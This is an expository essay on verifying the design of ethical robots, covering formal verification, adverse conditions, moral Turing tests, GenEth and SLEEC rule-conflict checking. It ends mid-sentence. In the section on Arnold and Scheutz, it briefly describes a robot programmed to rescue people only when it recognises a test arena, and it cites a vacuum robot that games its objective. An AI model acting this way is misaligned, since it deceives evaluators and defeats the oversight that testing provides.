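# Verifying the design of ethical robots under adverse conditions

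## What must be shown, and what counts as an adverse condition

An ethical robot is a robot that chooses its actions under explicit rules or scores about harm, duties or permissions. The term describes how engineers built the part that decides, and does not imply that the machine understands morality. Most autonomous robots have no such rules or scores, but more and more of them work near people. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of robotics and formal-methods researchers, lists driverless cars, space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and domestic assistance among the current uses. Verifying the design of an ethical robot means producing evidence that it will behave as its designers specified. That evidence must remain valid under adverse conditions, such as when a sensor fails, the lights go out or somebody tries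 to fool the robot.

### A robot, a person and a hole

The running example is a thought experiment by the roboticist Winfield (2014), from *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. A robot is heading towards a goal, and there is a hole in the ground ahead. A person is walking towards the same hole. The robot's sensors detect both the hole and the person, and it has four possible next actions: stand still, turn left, carry on straight ahead or move right. Standing still and turning left are both safe for the robot. If it carries on straight ahead, it falls into the hole, and if it moves right, it will probably collide with the person.

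A robot built only to stay intact and avoid bumping into people would discard the move to the right, even though a collision might keep the person out of the hole and a bump does less harm than a fall. Under Winfield's rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself; otherwise it picks the action with the least unsafe outcome for her. Winfield claimed only that even "minimally ethical" robots could be useful, not that an ethicist would accept such a robot as ethical.

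An ethical governor applies ethical rules of this kind by checking proposed actions against them and removing or reordering those actions before the robot acts. Winfield's governor is a consequence engine that simulates each available action and selects by predicted harm. According to the robotics site Robohub, the engine runs alongside the ordinary controller and blocks bad actions, but never issues commands of its own. Twice a second, it simulates about 30 possible next actions.

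### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To get permission to use this robot, its designers could claim that it performs its task of reaching the goal, that it is safe, or that it makes the ethical choice they designed it to make. That choice is to step in when the person is about to fall and the robot can reach her, even though this means a collision and some lost time.

Showing that a robot is safe does not show that it is ethical. Farrell and colleagues use the usual definition of safety, "something bad never happens", and distinguish passive safety, where the system remains safe if it performs no action at all. A robot that freezes at the first sign of trouble does well on passive safety but lets the person walk into the hole. The two claims can even conflict. If an engineer makes "the robot never touches a person" a safety requirement, every rescue counts as a violation. Winfield,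 Blum and Liu, who reported the first experiments with the scenario in *Towards an ethical robot*, write that robots must be "more than just safe" if people are to trust them.

In practice, the claims also differ in whether they can be proved. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilt the scenario as a small computer model and proved that the robot always reached its target. The paper could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Instead, it proved a narrower statement about what the robot does when it believes that someone is in danger and within reach.

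The number of people saved is poor evidence for the ethical claim, because it depends on the robot's speed, the accuracy of its sensors and luck as well as on the quality of its decisions. A robot that decides correctly will still fail to save someone who is too far away, and even a robot with no governor will save her if its route happens to cross her path.

### Specification, verification and validation

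To check a claim about a robot, engineers first need a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour required of it. Verification is showing that a system meets its specification, while validation is showing that the specification and the system serve the purpose people have for them. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, engineers verify a product by showing that it complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, through test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. They validate it by showing that it serves its intended purpose in the intended environment, with typical users and realistic conditions. In the hole setting, verification means checking that the robot intercepts the person whenever its specification requires it to, and validation means checking whether people who walk near holes want a robot that runs into them.

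Formal verification, the most exacting way to do the first job, uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search instead of trials. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to check. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a specific run in which the property fails. One common technique, model checking, automatically searches every possible execution of a model or program for a counterexample. For the hole robot, the system is the governor and the machine it sits in, and the environment is the floor, the hole and whatever the person may do. The property might be "if the robot has a safe path to a person in danger, she does not fall".

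The first difficulty is modelling the environment. Engineers who verify device drivers or memory circuits usually over-approximate it. They let the environment do anything within loose limits, including things that could never happen, so that a positive result covers everything that could. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this carries over to machines working among people, because the checker is likely to return too many spurious bugs. If the person in the model can move in any direction at any speed, the tool will report that she can leap into the hole before any robot could move. This is true of the model but doesn't help the designer, who has to restrict what the person can do. Each restriction is an environment assumption, a statement about the world on which the result depends.

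### If φ, then ψ

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of a verification result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the hole robot, φ might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

- the person walks no faster than 1.5 metres a second and holds her course for at least the half-second that one cycle of the consequence engine takes;
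- the sensors place her within 10 centimetres of where she is;
- the hole is where the map shows it.

And ψ is the requirement that she does not fall if the robot has a safe path to her.

A result of this form is a conditional, so it guarantees nothing when the assumptions in φ are false. If the person breaks into a run, the robot may still save her, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it. The result is therefore more useful when φ contains fewer and weaker assumptions. Seshia and colleagues add that the robot should be able to check φ while it operates, so a designer may have to settle for a stronger assumption if the weakest one is too hard to monitor.

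Russell and colleagues identify two ways in which a verified machine can still fail people. First, φ may be false in the world. For example, if somebody has widened the hole since the survey, the safe path on the map could now run over the edge. Second, the robot may satisfy ψ but produce results that people dislike. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt. An ethical robot could fail in the same way if ψ rewarded the number of people turned back from the hole, because the best strategy would be to herd people towards the hole first.

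The two failures can also combine, when harm results because the robot satisfies ψ while φ is false. This deserves more attention for ethical robots than for ordinary ones. Suppose a sensor error of one metre makes a bystander appear to be about to fall. An ordinary collision-avoiding robot with the same error would probably just keep further away from her than necessary. The ethical robot has a rule that permits a collision to prevent a fall, so even with its governor working perfectly, it knocks over someone who was in no danger.

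Further proof cannot correct a wrong ψ. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" against which to check the specification. The specification can therefore only be validated, which relies on judgement.

One partial remedy for a false φ is to assume less about the world and guarantee less about it. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that nobody will ever have a precise model of the real world, so engineers should verify the robot's choices rather than the outcomes. The aim is to show that the robot never selects an option that it believes will lead to something bad, where a belief is any item of information held in the program, true or not. The result is a belief-relative guarantee, a proof that the robot chooses correctly given its beliefs, whether or not they are true. This helps in judging the ethical design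 by itself, because it distinguishes a robot that knowingly lets the person fall from one that never registered her. It does not ensure that the robot will protect her if its camera is broken.

### Adverse conditions

An adverse condition is a circumstance that makes the specified behaviour harder to achieve. It may be a fault, a harsh environment, an unforeseen situation or an opponent's action. These differ mainly in what engineers have to do about them, and less in what happens to the robot. In all four cases below, the hole robot loses track of the person, but each case requires different evidence.

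Random faults and noise have a frequency that engineers can measure and use in calculations. If a range sensor drops one reading in a hundred, independently and at random, and the governor can cope with two missed readings in a row, the chance that any given three in a row all go missing is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Some verification tools use probabilities throughout. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned components, the verifier draws environment states from a stated probability distribution, so its results are probabilistic. Testing also works for random faults. If the robot's true failure rate were one in a thousand, 3,000 independent runs would all succeed only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000), so a clean record of that length is decent evidence that the rate is lower.

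If the hole is in an unlit mine and the robot has only a camera, it loses every reading for as long as the darkness lasts. Multiplying small probabilities is then meaningless because the failures share a cause. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) lists other harsh conditions, including radiation, fire, strong currents, bad weather, pressure and lack of atmosphere, along with the delays and weak sensing that hamper remote operators. Drones in a mine must also work without satellite positioning. One project that Farrell and colleagues describe focused on getting a drone to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as signal loss.

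Engineers know about these conditions in advance, so they can design for them and write the limits into φ. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, shows how much work this takes for radiation alone. Radiation affects the metal of the frame, the plastic insulation, the lubricants and the state of the electronics. Designers are to combine an analysis of those effects with the mission length and forecast dose rate, and record how long each part should last. Statistics from a clean, well-lit laboratory cannot replace this analysis, however many runs they cover.

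This sort of preparation does not cover unforeseen situations, because nobody has written them down. For example, someone comes towards the hole under an open umbrella, and the robot's vision software, whose training images contained few umbrellas, does not classify her as a person. Farrell and colleagues give the umbrella example, along with new kinds of road furniture and a picture of a person on a moving bus that a vehicle mistakes for a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible even to name all the variables needed to model rush-hour traffic. More tests of the familiar kind do not help, because they leave out the unforeseen case too. Engineers can still fit a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether a requirement or an environment assumption still holds, and a fallback, a reduced behaviour that the robot switches to when the monitor reports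 a violation.

Finally, someone may want the person to fall, or want the robot to look dangerous. This opponent might dazzle the camera as she nears the edge or stick a printed pattern on her coat, then watch what the robot does and adapt. Learned vision systems are vulnerable to such interference. Seshia and colleagues cite work in which alterations too small for a human to notice caused misclassification.

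### Why averages fail against an opponent

Average-case evidence shows how often the robot fails when conditions arise with given frequencies, while worst-case evidence shows that it does not fail in any condition within given limits. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026), whose background chapter also covers ordinary computing, distinguishes the two by noting that only average-case analysis assumes a distribution over inputs.

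For random faults the assumption is reasonable, because a loose connector fails regardless of where the person is. Suppose the governor goes wrong on exactly one of a thousand possible approaches to the hole. If people arrive by all thousand equally often, one in a thousand is at risk, and whoever approves the robot can decide whether that is tolerable. But an opponent who discovers the bad approach can steer people along it every time, which raises the failure rate from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent without any change to the robot. A clean test record would not rule out such a flaw, because 3,000 random trials miss it about one time in twenty, and the opponent has no reason to search at random.

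Collecting more data does not protect the average either. If a robot estimates its distance from a person by averaging many readings, independent noise tends to cancel as the readings accumulate. But if an adversary controls one reading in five and shifts each by two metres, the average moves by 40 centimetres, whether there are ten readings or ten thousand. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) ranks adversaries by strength, from one that resamples some of the data, through a stochastic one, to an adaptive one. Write η for the share of the data the adversary may change, n for the number of data points and d for the number of quantities in the estimate. The paper shows that the resampling adversary can shift the ordinary average by an amount of the order of √(ηd/n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Against the adaptive adversary, the possible shift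 in any estimator includes a further term proportional to η, which no amount of data removes.

Designing everything for the worst case can make a system too cautious. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on average performance as accurate yet brittle and training against worst-case disturbances as robust yet conservative. It proposes a middle way in which a system withstands most disturbances but not all. That seems reasonable for a noisy sensor, but it is a weak defence against someone who is looking for the remaining disturbances. Still, an overly conservative hole robot isn't harmless, because if it distrusts every reading, it will hesitate while the person walks on.

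Worst-case evidence also needs its own φ. No proof covers an opponent who can do anything, since he could rewrite the governor or push the person in. The designers have to state what he can alter, for example what the camera receives but not the map or the program, and the guarantee holds only while he stays within those limits.

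## Judging a robot's ethics by its answers or by its design

Someone who has to approve the hole robot could gather evidence about its ethics in two ways. She could give it moral problems and compare its choices with people's. Or she could check that its decision process follows the rules its designers wrote down.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000), in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, adapted it into a moral Turing test. The conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the questioner identifies it no more often than chance. They noticed that a machine would fail if it always behaved better than people, because it would be easy to spot. So they also described a comparative version, in which a judge sees pairs of actions,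 one by a person and one by a machine, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge does not choose its actions significantly more often than the person's.

These two versions can give opposite results for the same answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, researchers showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, participants saw ten pairs of written answers explaining why an action was right or wrong. Before they knew where the answers came from, they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness, which is consistent with passing the comparative version. When then asked which answers came from a computer, they did better than chance,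 so GPT-4 failed the original version. In both cases they judged short pieces of writing, which is quite different from judging how a robot acts near a hole.

### GenEth

The best-known use of the idea for autonomous machines is in Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014). They built a program that works out an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree, then compared the principle's verdicts with those of ethicists. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

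GenEth represents an action as a row of whole numbers, one for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case is the row for the better action minus the row for the worse one. In the assisted-driving example, the question is whether the car should take control from the driver. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for the lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 for the lane and +1 for autonomy. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case is +2 for the lane, −2 for autonomy and 0 for the rest.

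GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which learns explicit rules from examples. It starts from a principle that rates every action as preferable to every other, then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects every case with the verdict reversed. If this also excludes a correct verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. When an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical numbers, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name another feature or use a finer scale. Six driving cases produced a principle with five alternative clauses, and an engineer can trace each clause to the cases behind it.

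Anderson and Anderson then ran what they call an Ethical Turing Test. It had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched GenEth's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth.

The GenEth test is weaker evidence than its overall agreement rate suggests. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he or she matched GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four matched it on 95 of 112, or 85 per cent, with the lowest individual score being 21 of 28. More importantly, GenEth had learned its principles from 17 of the 28 questions, so only 11 were new to it, and the overall rate combines both groups. If every disagreement was on a new question, agreement on the new ones would be only 38 out of 55, or 69 per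 cent. The test also had no pass mark beyond a "significant number" of matches.

### Arnold and Scheutz's case for verification

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to using a Turing-style test for morality at all, not just to the size of the sample. Such a test measures how closely a machine resembles a person, and they think this is a flawed basis even if the test uses accountable actions instead of conversation. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, a later paper on the debate, traces the objection to autonomy, which Arnold and Scheutz count among the necessary conditions of morality. On that reading, no score on an imitation test could strictly verify morality.

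They also argue that such tests are vulnerable to deception, to inadequate reasoning and to moral performance below what the system is capable of. A manufacturer could deceive testers by programming the hole robot to rescue people whenever it recognises the test arena and to ignore them elsewhere. If everyone who walked towards the hole during the trials wore a helmet, a robot that steps in front of anybody in a helmet would get every answer right despite its inadequate reasoning.

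People may be too low a standard for a robot that is more capable than they are. The robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole simulates its options far faster than any bystander could think them through. A bystander who reacted too late would have an excuse, but a robot that did only as well would pass the test while failing to save people it could have saved.

Arnold and Scheutz instead propose verification, by which they mean designing transparent, accountable processes of reasoning that "reliably prefigure" how the system performs. The design should explicitly represent the norms on which it bases its decisions. This is stricter than requiring a system to meet its specification, because it also restricts how engineers may build the system. A system that behaves well still does not qualify if nobody can find the norms in it.

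The word "reliably" connects the argument to adverse conditions. Test answers show what the robot did in situations that somebody thought of. An engineer who knows the decision process can work out what the robot will do in other situations. For example, the hole robot steps in when its simulation predicts that the person will come to harm. In an unlit mine, the camera supplies no position for the person, so the simulation contains nobody who could be harmed. The engineer can work out at her desk, before anyone gets hurt, that the robot will drive on towards its goal.

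GenEth is a good demonstration because its principle is written out for anyone to read. An action satisfies one clause if it does at least one point better than the alternative on staying in lane, whatever else it does. It satisfies another if it does at least one point better on preventing imminent harm. A car might have to choose between staying in its lane and hitting a pedestrian, or leaving the lane and missing her. Staying satisfies the lane clause and leaving satisfies the harm clause, so the principle rates each action as preferable to the other, which in GenEth amounts to a tie. None of the eight driving questions offered this choice, so the agreement rate does not reveal the problem. Anderson and Anderson do say that a principle drawn from so few cases is incomplete, and that further cases would probably refine it.

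### Do good answers carry over to bad conditions?

The moral Turing test still has defenders. Bohn argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025, after Proudfoot's *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024). An everyday argument for the test is that we license people by examining them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, describes how a person in a responsible position shows the necessary understanding and skill in an examination. We license drivers without looking inside their heads, so on this argument a robot should not have to be transparent either.

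I think Charisi and colleagues also give the best answer, which is that people have more or less the same "hardware" and reasoning capabilities, whereas engineers can build machines in many different ways.

An examiner can leave most things out of a driving test because any human candidate will already know them, but a machine may not. Charisi and colleagues cite the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. People don't find this a dilemma, so no ethicist would put it on a questionnaire.

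The test questions also don't show how a robot would handle faults, because they include the facts it would have to detect. In one of GenEth's driving cases, there is a bale of hay in the lane, a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes, and the description includes the assumption that the system can determine all of this. Anderson and Anderson deliberately leave time and probability out of the principle and assign them to the components that estimate each feature's current value. The 88 per cent therefore measures how well GenEth ranks actions when those values are correct. If a dirty sensor misses the vehicle behind, the principle will rank the actions correctly for a road with no vehicle there, and that ranking may be wrong for the real situation.

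Manipulation is a worse problem, as another of the driving cases shows. If a driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, with the navigation system set for one, the car should leave the driver in control, but it should take over from a driver who is greatly exceeding the limit without such an excuse. Even if every ethicist agreed with both answers, a reckless driver could fool a car that relies on the navigation setting to tell the cases apart by typing in the address of a hospital. Briggs uses a simple task in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* to argue more generally that selecting the right action in a well-formed moral problem is necessary but not sufficient, because people may trick the machine about which problem it is in.

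Verification does not automatically catch the hospital trick either. Engineers could prove that the car leaves the driver in control whenever the destination is a hospital, and a reckless driver could still keep control by entering a hospital as the destination. But with an explicit design, an engineer can see which input the verdict depends on and ask who controls it.

If a machine keeps learning, even good answers to an ethics test can soon be out of date. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later, after users had taught it to make morally questionable statements, which required no technical knowledge. A moral Turing test on the morning of the release would not have covered what Tay then learned from those users.

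### A verified policy can still be a bad one

Verification can show that a robot conforms to an ethical policy, but not that the policy is good.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025) report in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making* that most work on machine ethics offers no evaluation, or only an informal one. In their method for checking a policy, human experts write the ethical rules, whose conditions can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Software then turns the rules into a graph and searches it for gaps, contradictions, loops and redundant rules.

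Contradictions of this kind are easy to miss by eye. Suppose the hole robot has these rules:

- if a person is near the hole and walking towards it, she is in danger;
- if she is in danger and within reach, step in front of her;
- if a person is near the hole, walking towards it and within reach, do not step in front of her.

No two of the rules conflict directly, but together they require the robot both to step in and not to. The search finds this contradiction without anyone devising a test case. Yet if the designers deleted the second rule and added "if she is in danger, carry on to the goal", the contradiction would disappear and the person would fall into the hole. A callous set of rules can pass the checks because they concern only how the rules are structured.

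*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), gives a more realistic example. A simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may get in its way, and people who fall into the river drown unless it rescues them. The robot derives its obligations from explicit reasons. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push them off. When the robot cannot meet both obligations, it follows an order of priority that it has learned. This is the sort of design Arnold and Scheutz ask for, because an engineer can see why the robot acted as it did.

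Dargasz writes that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another. Many people would say it had learned the wrong priority. A proof that the robot obeys its priorities would work just as well if their order were reversed, so it cannot show which order is right. In Dargasz's design, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, decides this by correcting the robot case by case.

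Arnold and Scheutz wanted to remove human judgement as the standard for behaviour, but people still rely on it when they choose the policy. Dyoub and Lisi leave this judgement to experts, and Anderson and Anderson to a consensus of ethicists. Scheutz and Malle argue that researchers should also find out what ordinary citizens expect of autonomous systems when lives are in danger, especially when somebody will die whatever the machine does. These groups may disagree. Charisi and colleagues add that regulators, designers and users may each want to set requirements, and that behaviour which is ethical in one region may be unethical in another.

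The two methods still differ, because under verification people judge a written policy and the proof then extends their judgement to every situation in the model. This provides far more than 28 answers could if the judgement was sound, but if it was mistaken, the robot will consistently repeat the mistake. People may also be tempted to choose a policy because it is easy to formalise. Charisi and colleagues warn that the ethical theory that is easiest to implement may not be the one that society trusts most, and give utilitarianism in driverless cars as an example.

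### Putting the answers to work on the design

Comparing answers is most useful for validation, because it shows whether people accept the policy. It may also be the main option for a system that learned its behaviour and has no readable rules, since formal verification would need a symbolic representation of what the system has learned. Charisi and colleagues discuss Ethical Turing Tests as an existing attempt to validate such systems, but add that every objection to Turing's original test arguably also applies to the ethical one.

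One precaution is to keep the test questions out of the training data. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes using the test as a design goal, and describes a simulated world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but if engineers train a system to match human verdicts, its agreement with those same verdicts in a test shows only that the training worked.

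Verification can give designers better questions to ask ethicists, because a checker can find cases that the policy handles oddly. For GenEth, they would ask whether a car should stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or leave the lane and avoid her. The ethicists could presumably answer quickly, and the program could learn a new principle without the tie. The fake hospital trip would be a harder question, because the ethicists would have to say what the car should do when it cannot tell whether the driver is lying. Always assuming a lie will sometimes delay a dying passenger, while never assuming one will let any driver speed by claiming an emergency.

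## Writing ethical requirements that can be checked

Once ethicists have decided cases such as the fake hospital trip, engineers have to turn the answers into requirements that software can check. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that it is very difficult to write down for a machine what seems obviously reasonable to people. Most people would agree, for example, that the hole robot should warn people in time without frightening them. Before a tool can check this, somebody has to define "in time" and "frightening", and decide what the robot should do if its loudspeaker is broken.

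### From hazards to proxies

Designers who follow BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, start by looking for ethical hazards. Luckcuck explains in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that an ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, which means anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. In the current edition of the guide, BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones. The hole is a physical hazard, but a robot that rushes up to someone who is afraid of it creates a psychological hazard even if it never touches them.

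Luckcuck argues that designers should remove ethical hazards before the robot goes into use, and that leaving people to discover the harms afterwards is by definition unethical. But a list of hazards doesn't specify what the robot should do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for specifying this in SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements, each written as a trigger, a required response and exceptions.

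The example is ALMI, a prototype home robot with wheels and an arm, for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its two tasks. ALMI helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and calls emergency support if she is lying on the floor or there is a fire.

The engineers first list what the robot can sense and do. Some capabilities raise ethical questions, such as a camera's effect on privacy. A principle can also make other capabilities necessary. For example, if the robot can tell that a patient is unwell, a duty of care means that it also needs a way to fetch help. A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users then chooses the principles that apply. For each principle, they look for a proxy, something the robot can act on that stands in for the principle. For ALMI, the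 proxy for human autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot establishes through voice recognition.

A proxy is easier to measure than the principle it stands for, but the two don't always match. A confused user may say yes to everything, and a user with slurred speech may refuse without the robot understanding her. Proving that the robot follows a rule based on the proxy therefore doesn't prove that it respects the principle.

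Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, add a step before writing the rules. They record human values as goals alongside the system's functional goals, so that people can negotiate conflicts between them before the system is built.

### Rules with exceptions

A SLEEC rule begins with an event, such as a smoke alarm. If the event occurs and any stated condition is true, the robot must respond, usually within a time limit. An exception can replace the response with a different one or cancel the rule. Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI, which in plain English are:

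- **R1:** when it is meal time, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case remind her later;
- **R2:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes;
- **R3:** when someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Each rule seems sensible by itself. To find out whether the robot can obey them together, Calinescu and colleagues translate each one into a process, a formal description of every sequence of events the rule allows. They use a language called tock-CSP, in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker called FDR then checks the rules in pairs for conflicts and redundancies. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both.

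Suppose ALMI finds the user on the floor at noon and she refuses help. R3 then forbids a call until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, so R2 requires a call by 12:03. At 12:03, R2 does not allow another tock until the robot has called, but R3 still forbids the call. The combined process is stuck, and FDR can report the sequence of events that led there.

A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it too. For example, the rule "when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 5 minutes" would be redundant, because every sequence that satisfies R2 also satisfies it. Redundancy is harmless by itself, but it may mean that whoever wrote the rule meant something else.

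Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban in R3 from four minutes to one. R2 allows two minutes, so the robot always has at least one minute in which it may call. But if the alarm sounds just after the user refuses help, the robot still has to wait most of a minute during a fire. The change also weakens the user's refusal when there is no fire, because the robot may call after one minute instead of four. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and kept the four-minute ban at all other times.

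Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict that appears only when three rules are combined, like the earlier one about stepping in front of a person near the hole. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a tool that translates the rules into logic, can analyse the whole set together. It checks for conflicts and redundancies, for insufficient rules, which fail to prevent some stated harm, and for overly restrictive rules, which block something the robot is meant to do.

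R3 is too restrictive. An unconscious user cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for help when the user needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that it applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. ALMI therefore needs a new way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

The change also helps if the robot's microphone fails. Under the old rule, the robot would hear no assent and treat the silence as a refusal. Under the new rule, if it uses the same microphone to detect a response, it will classify the user as unresponsive and call.

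A robot can still break rules that are consistent, so the last check compares a model of the robot's design with its rules. In one ALMI design, the engineers had accidentally made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and five tocks passed before the robot called, one more than R3 allows.

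### A conflict that appears when the voice fails

The same method works for the hole robot. Rule A, for the physical hazard, requires the robot to warn a person near the hole by voice, or to step into her path if the voice has failed. Rule B, for a psychological hazard, requires it to stay two metres away from anyone who has asked for distance. If "near" means within 1.5 metres of the edge, the robot has to stand less than 1.5 metres from the person to block her path, which always breaks Rule B if she has asked for distance.

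In SLEEC form, with illustrative times, the relevant parts are:

- **Rule A:** when the robot detects a person and she is near the hole, warn her by voice within half a second, unless the voice has failed, in which case step into her path within half a second;
- **Rule B:** when the robot detects a person and she has asked for distance, do not step into her path within one second.

The robot repeats the detection every second while anyone is in view, so it applies the rules to the current facts. Three facts matter: whether the person is near the hole, whether she has asked for distance and whether the robot's voice has failed. The robot can obey both rules in seven of the eight possible combinations. For example, if its voice works, the robot calls out from two metres away. In the eighth combination, where all three facts are true, Rule A requires a step within half a second, but Rule B forbids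 that step for a full second.

Ordinary trials would probably miss this conflict. Suppose that one visitor in 50 asks for distance and that the voice is out of order one time in a thousand, regardless of who is there. The conflict then arises on one approach in 50,000, and 3,000 random trials have only about a 6 per cent chance of including it. A model checker examines the case where the voice has failed, however unlikely that is.

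The check depends on how people write the rules. If Rule A contained "step into her path" and Rule B contained "come within two metres", FDR would treat these as unrelated events and find no conflict, unless an engineer also stated that one involves the other. The rules must also cover possible failures. If Rule A required only a spoken warning, the two rules would be consistent, but a robot whose loudspeaker had failed would break Rule A. Designers therefore need to ask, for every response in the rules, what the robot should do if it can't carry it out.

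One way to resolve the conflict is to add the exception "unless she is near the hole and the voice has failed" to Rule B, so that the robot steps in under those conditions. Another is to add an exception to Rule A, so that the robot flashes its lights if the voice has failed and the person has asked for distance. This respects her request, but the robot needs lights and she may not look up.

### Who decides which rule takes priority

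FDR would accept either exception, because both make the rules consistent. Most people would probably let the robot step in, since a fall is worse than an unwelcome approach. But the person may have asked for distance because she is terrified of the robot and would run away if it came towards her. A programmer is unlikely to know this, but the people who make such requests might well mention it.

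Calinescu and colleagues leave it to stakeholders to resolve conflicts. In this case, the stakeholders would include visitors, whoever is responsible for safety at the site, and a lawyer who can say whether a request for distance limits the duty to prevent a fall. If they cannot agree, the process allows the project to be cancelled, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms. The researchers also admit that stakeholders still lack good methods for negotiating priorities and for deciding when a set of rules is complete enough.

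Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, give each ethical property a priority instead of writing exceptions. An action either violates a property or does not. Their software compares two actions from the highest priority level downwards and prefers the one with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. In their illustrative ranking, avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and respecting autonomy has priority 70.

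If the hole robot's voice works, a warning violates neither property, so the robot speaks. If the voice has failed, and the designers count standing by as causing serious harm, then standing by violates the property at 90 and stepping in violates only the one at 70. The robot therefore steps in, even though no one wrote an exception for a failed voice. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the software reports that it cannot decide between them, so that a person can make the decision.

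The ranking saves stakeholders from having to foresee every conflict, but it commits them to answers they have not considered. Anyone who ranks serious harm above autonomy because of the hole example has also done so for a climber who knowingly takes a risk. Because a violation is either present or absent, the ranking cannot distinguish a slight risk of a fall from a near certainty. The designers have to make that distinction when they define what counts as a violation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision may be inappropriate if the software has misclassified the situation.

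### Obligation and permission over time

SLEEC rules can require or forbid a response, but they cannot directly express that somebody may do something. Deontic logic, the logic of norms, has symbols for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Engineers need only one of these, such as obligation, to define the other two. An action is forbidden if there is an obligation to refrain from it, and permitted if there is not.

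*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) combines symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition with symbols for time, including "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". Each moment has a set of acceptable situations. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of them, permitted if it is true in at least one and forbidden if it is true in none.

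One of their formulas concerns COMPAS, software that assesses how likely a defendant is to reoffend:

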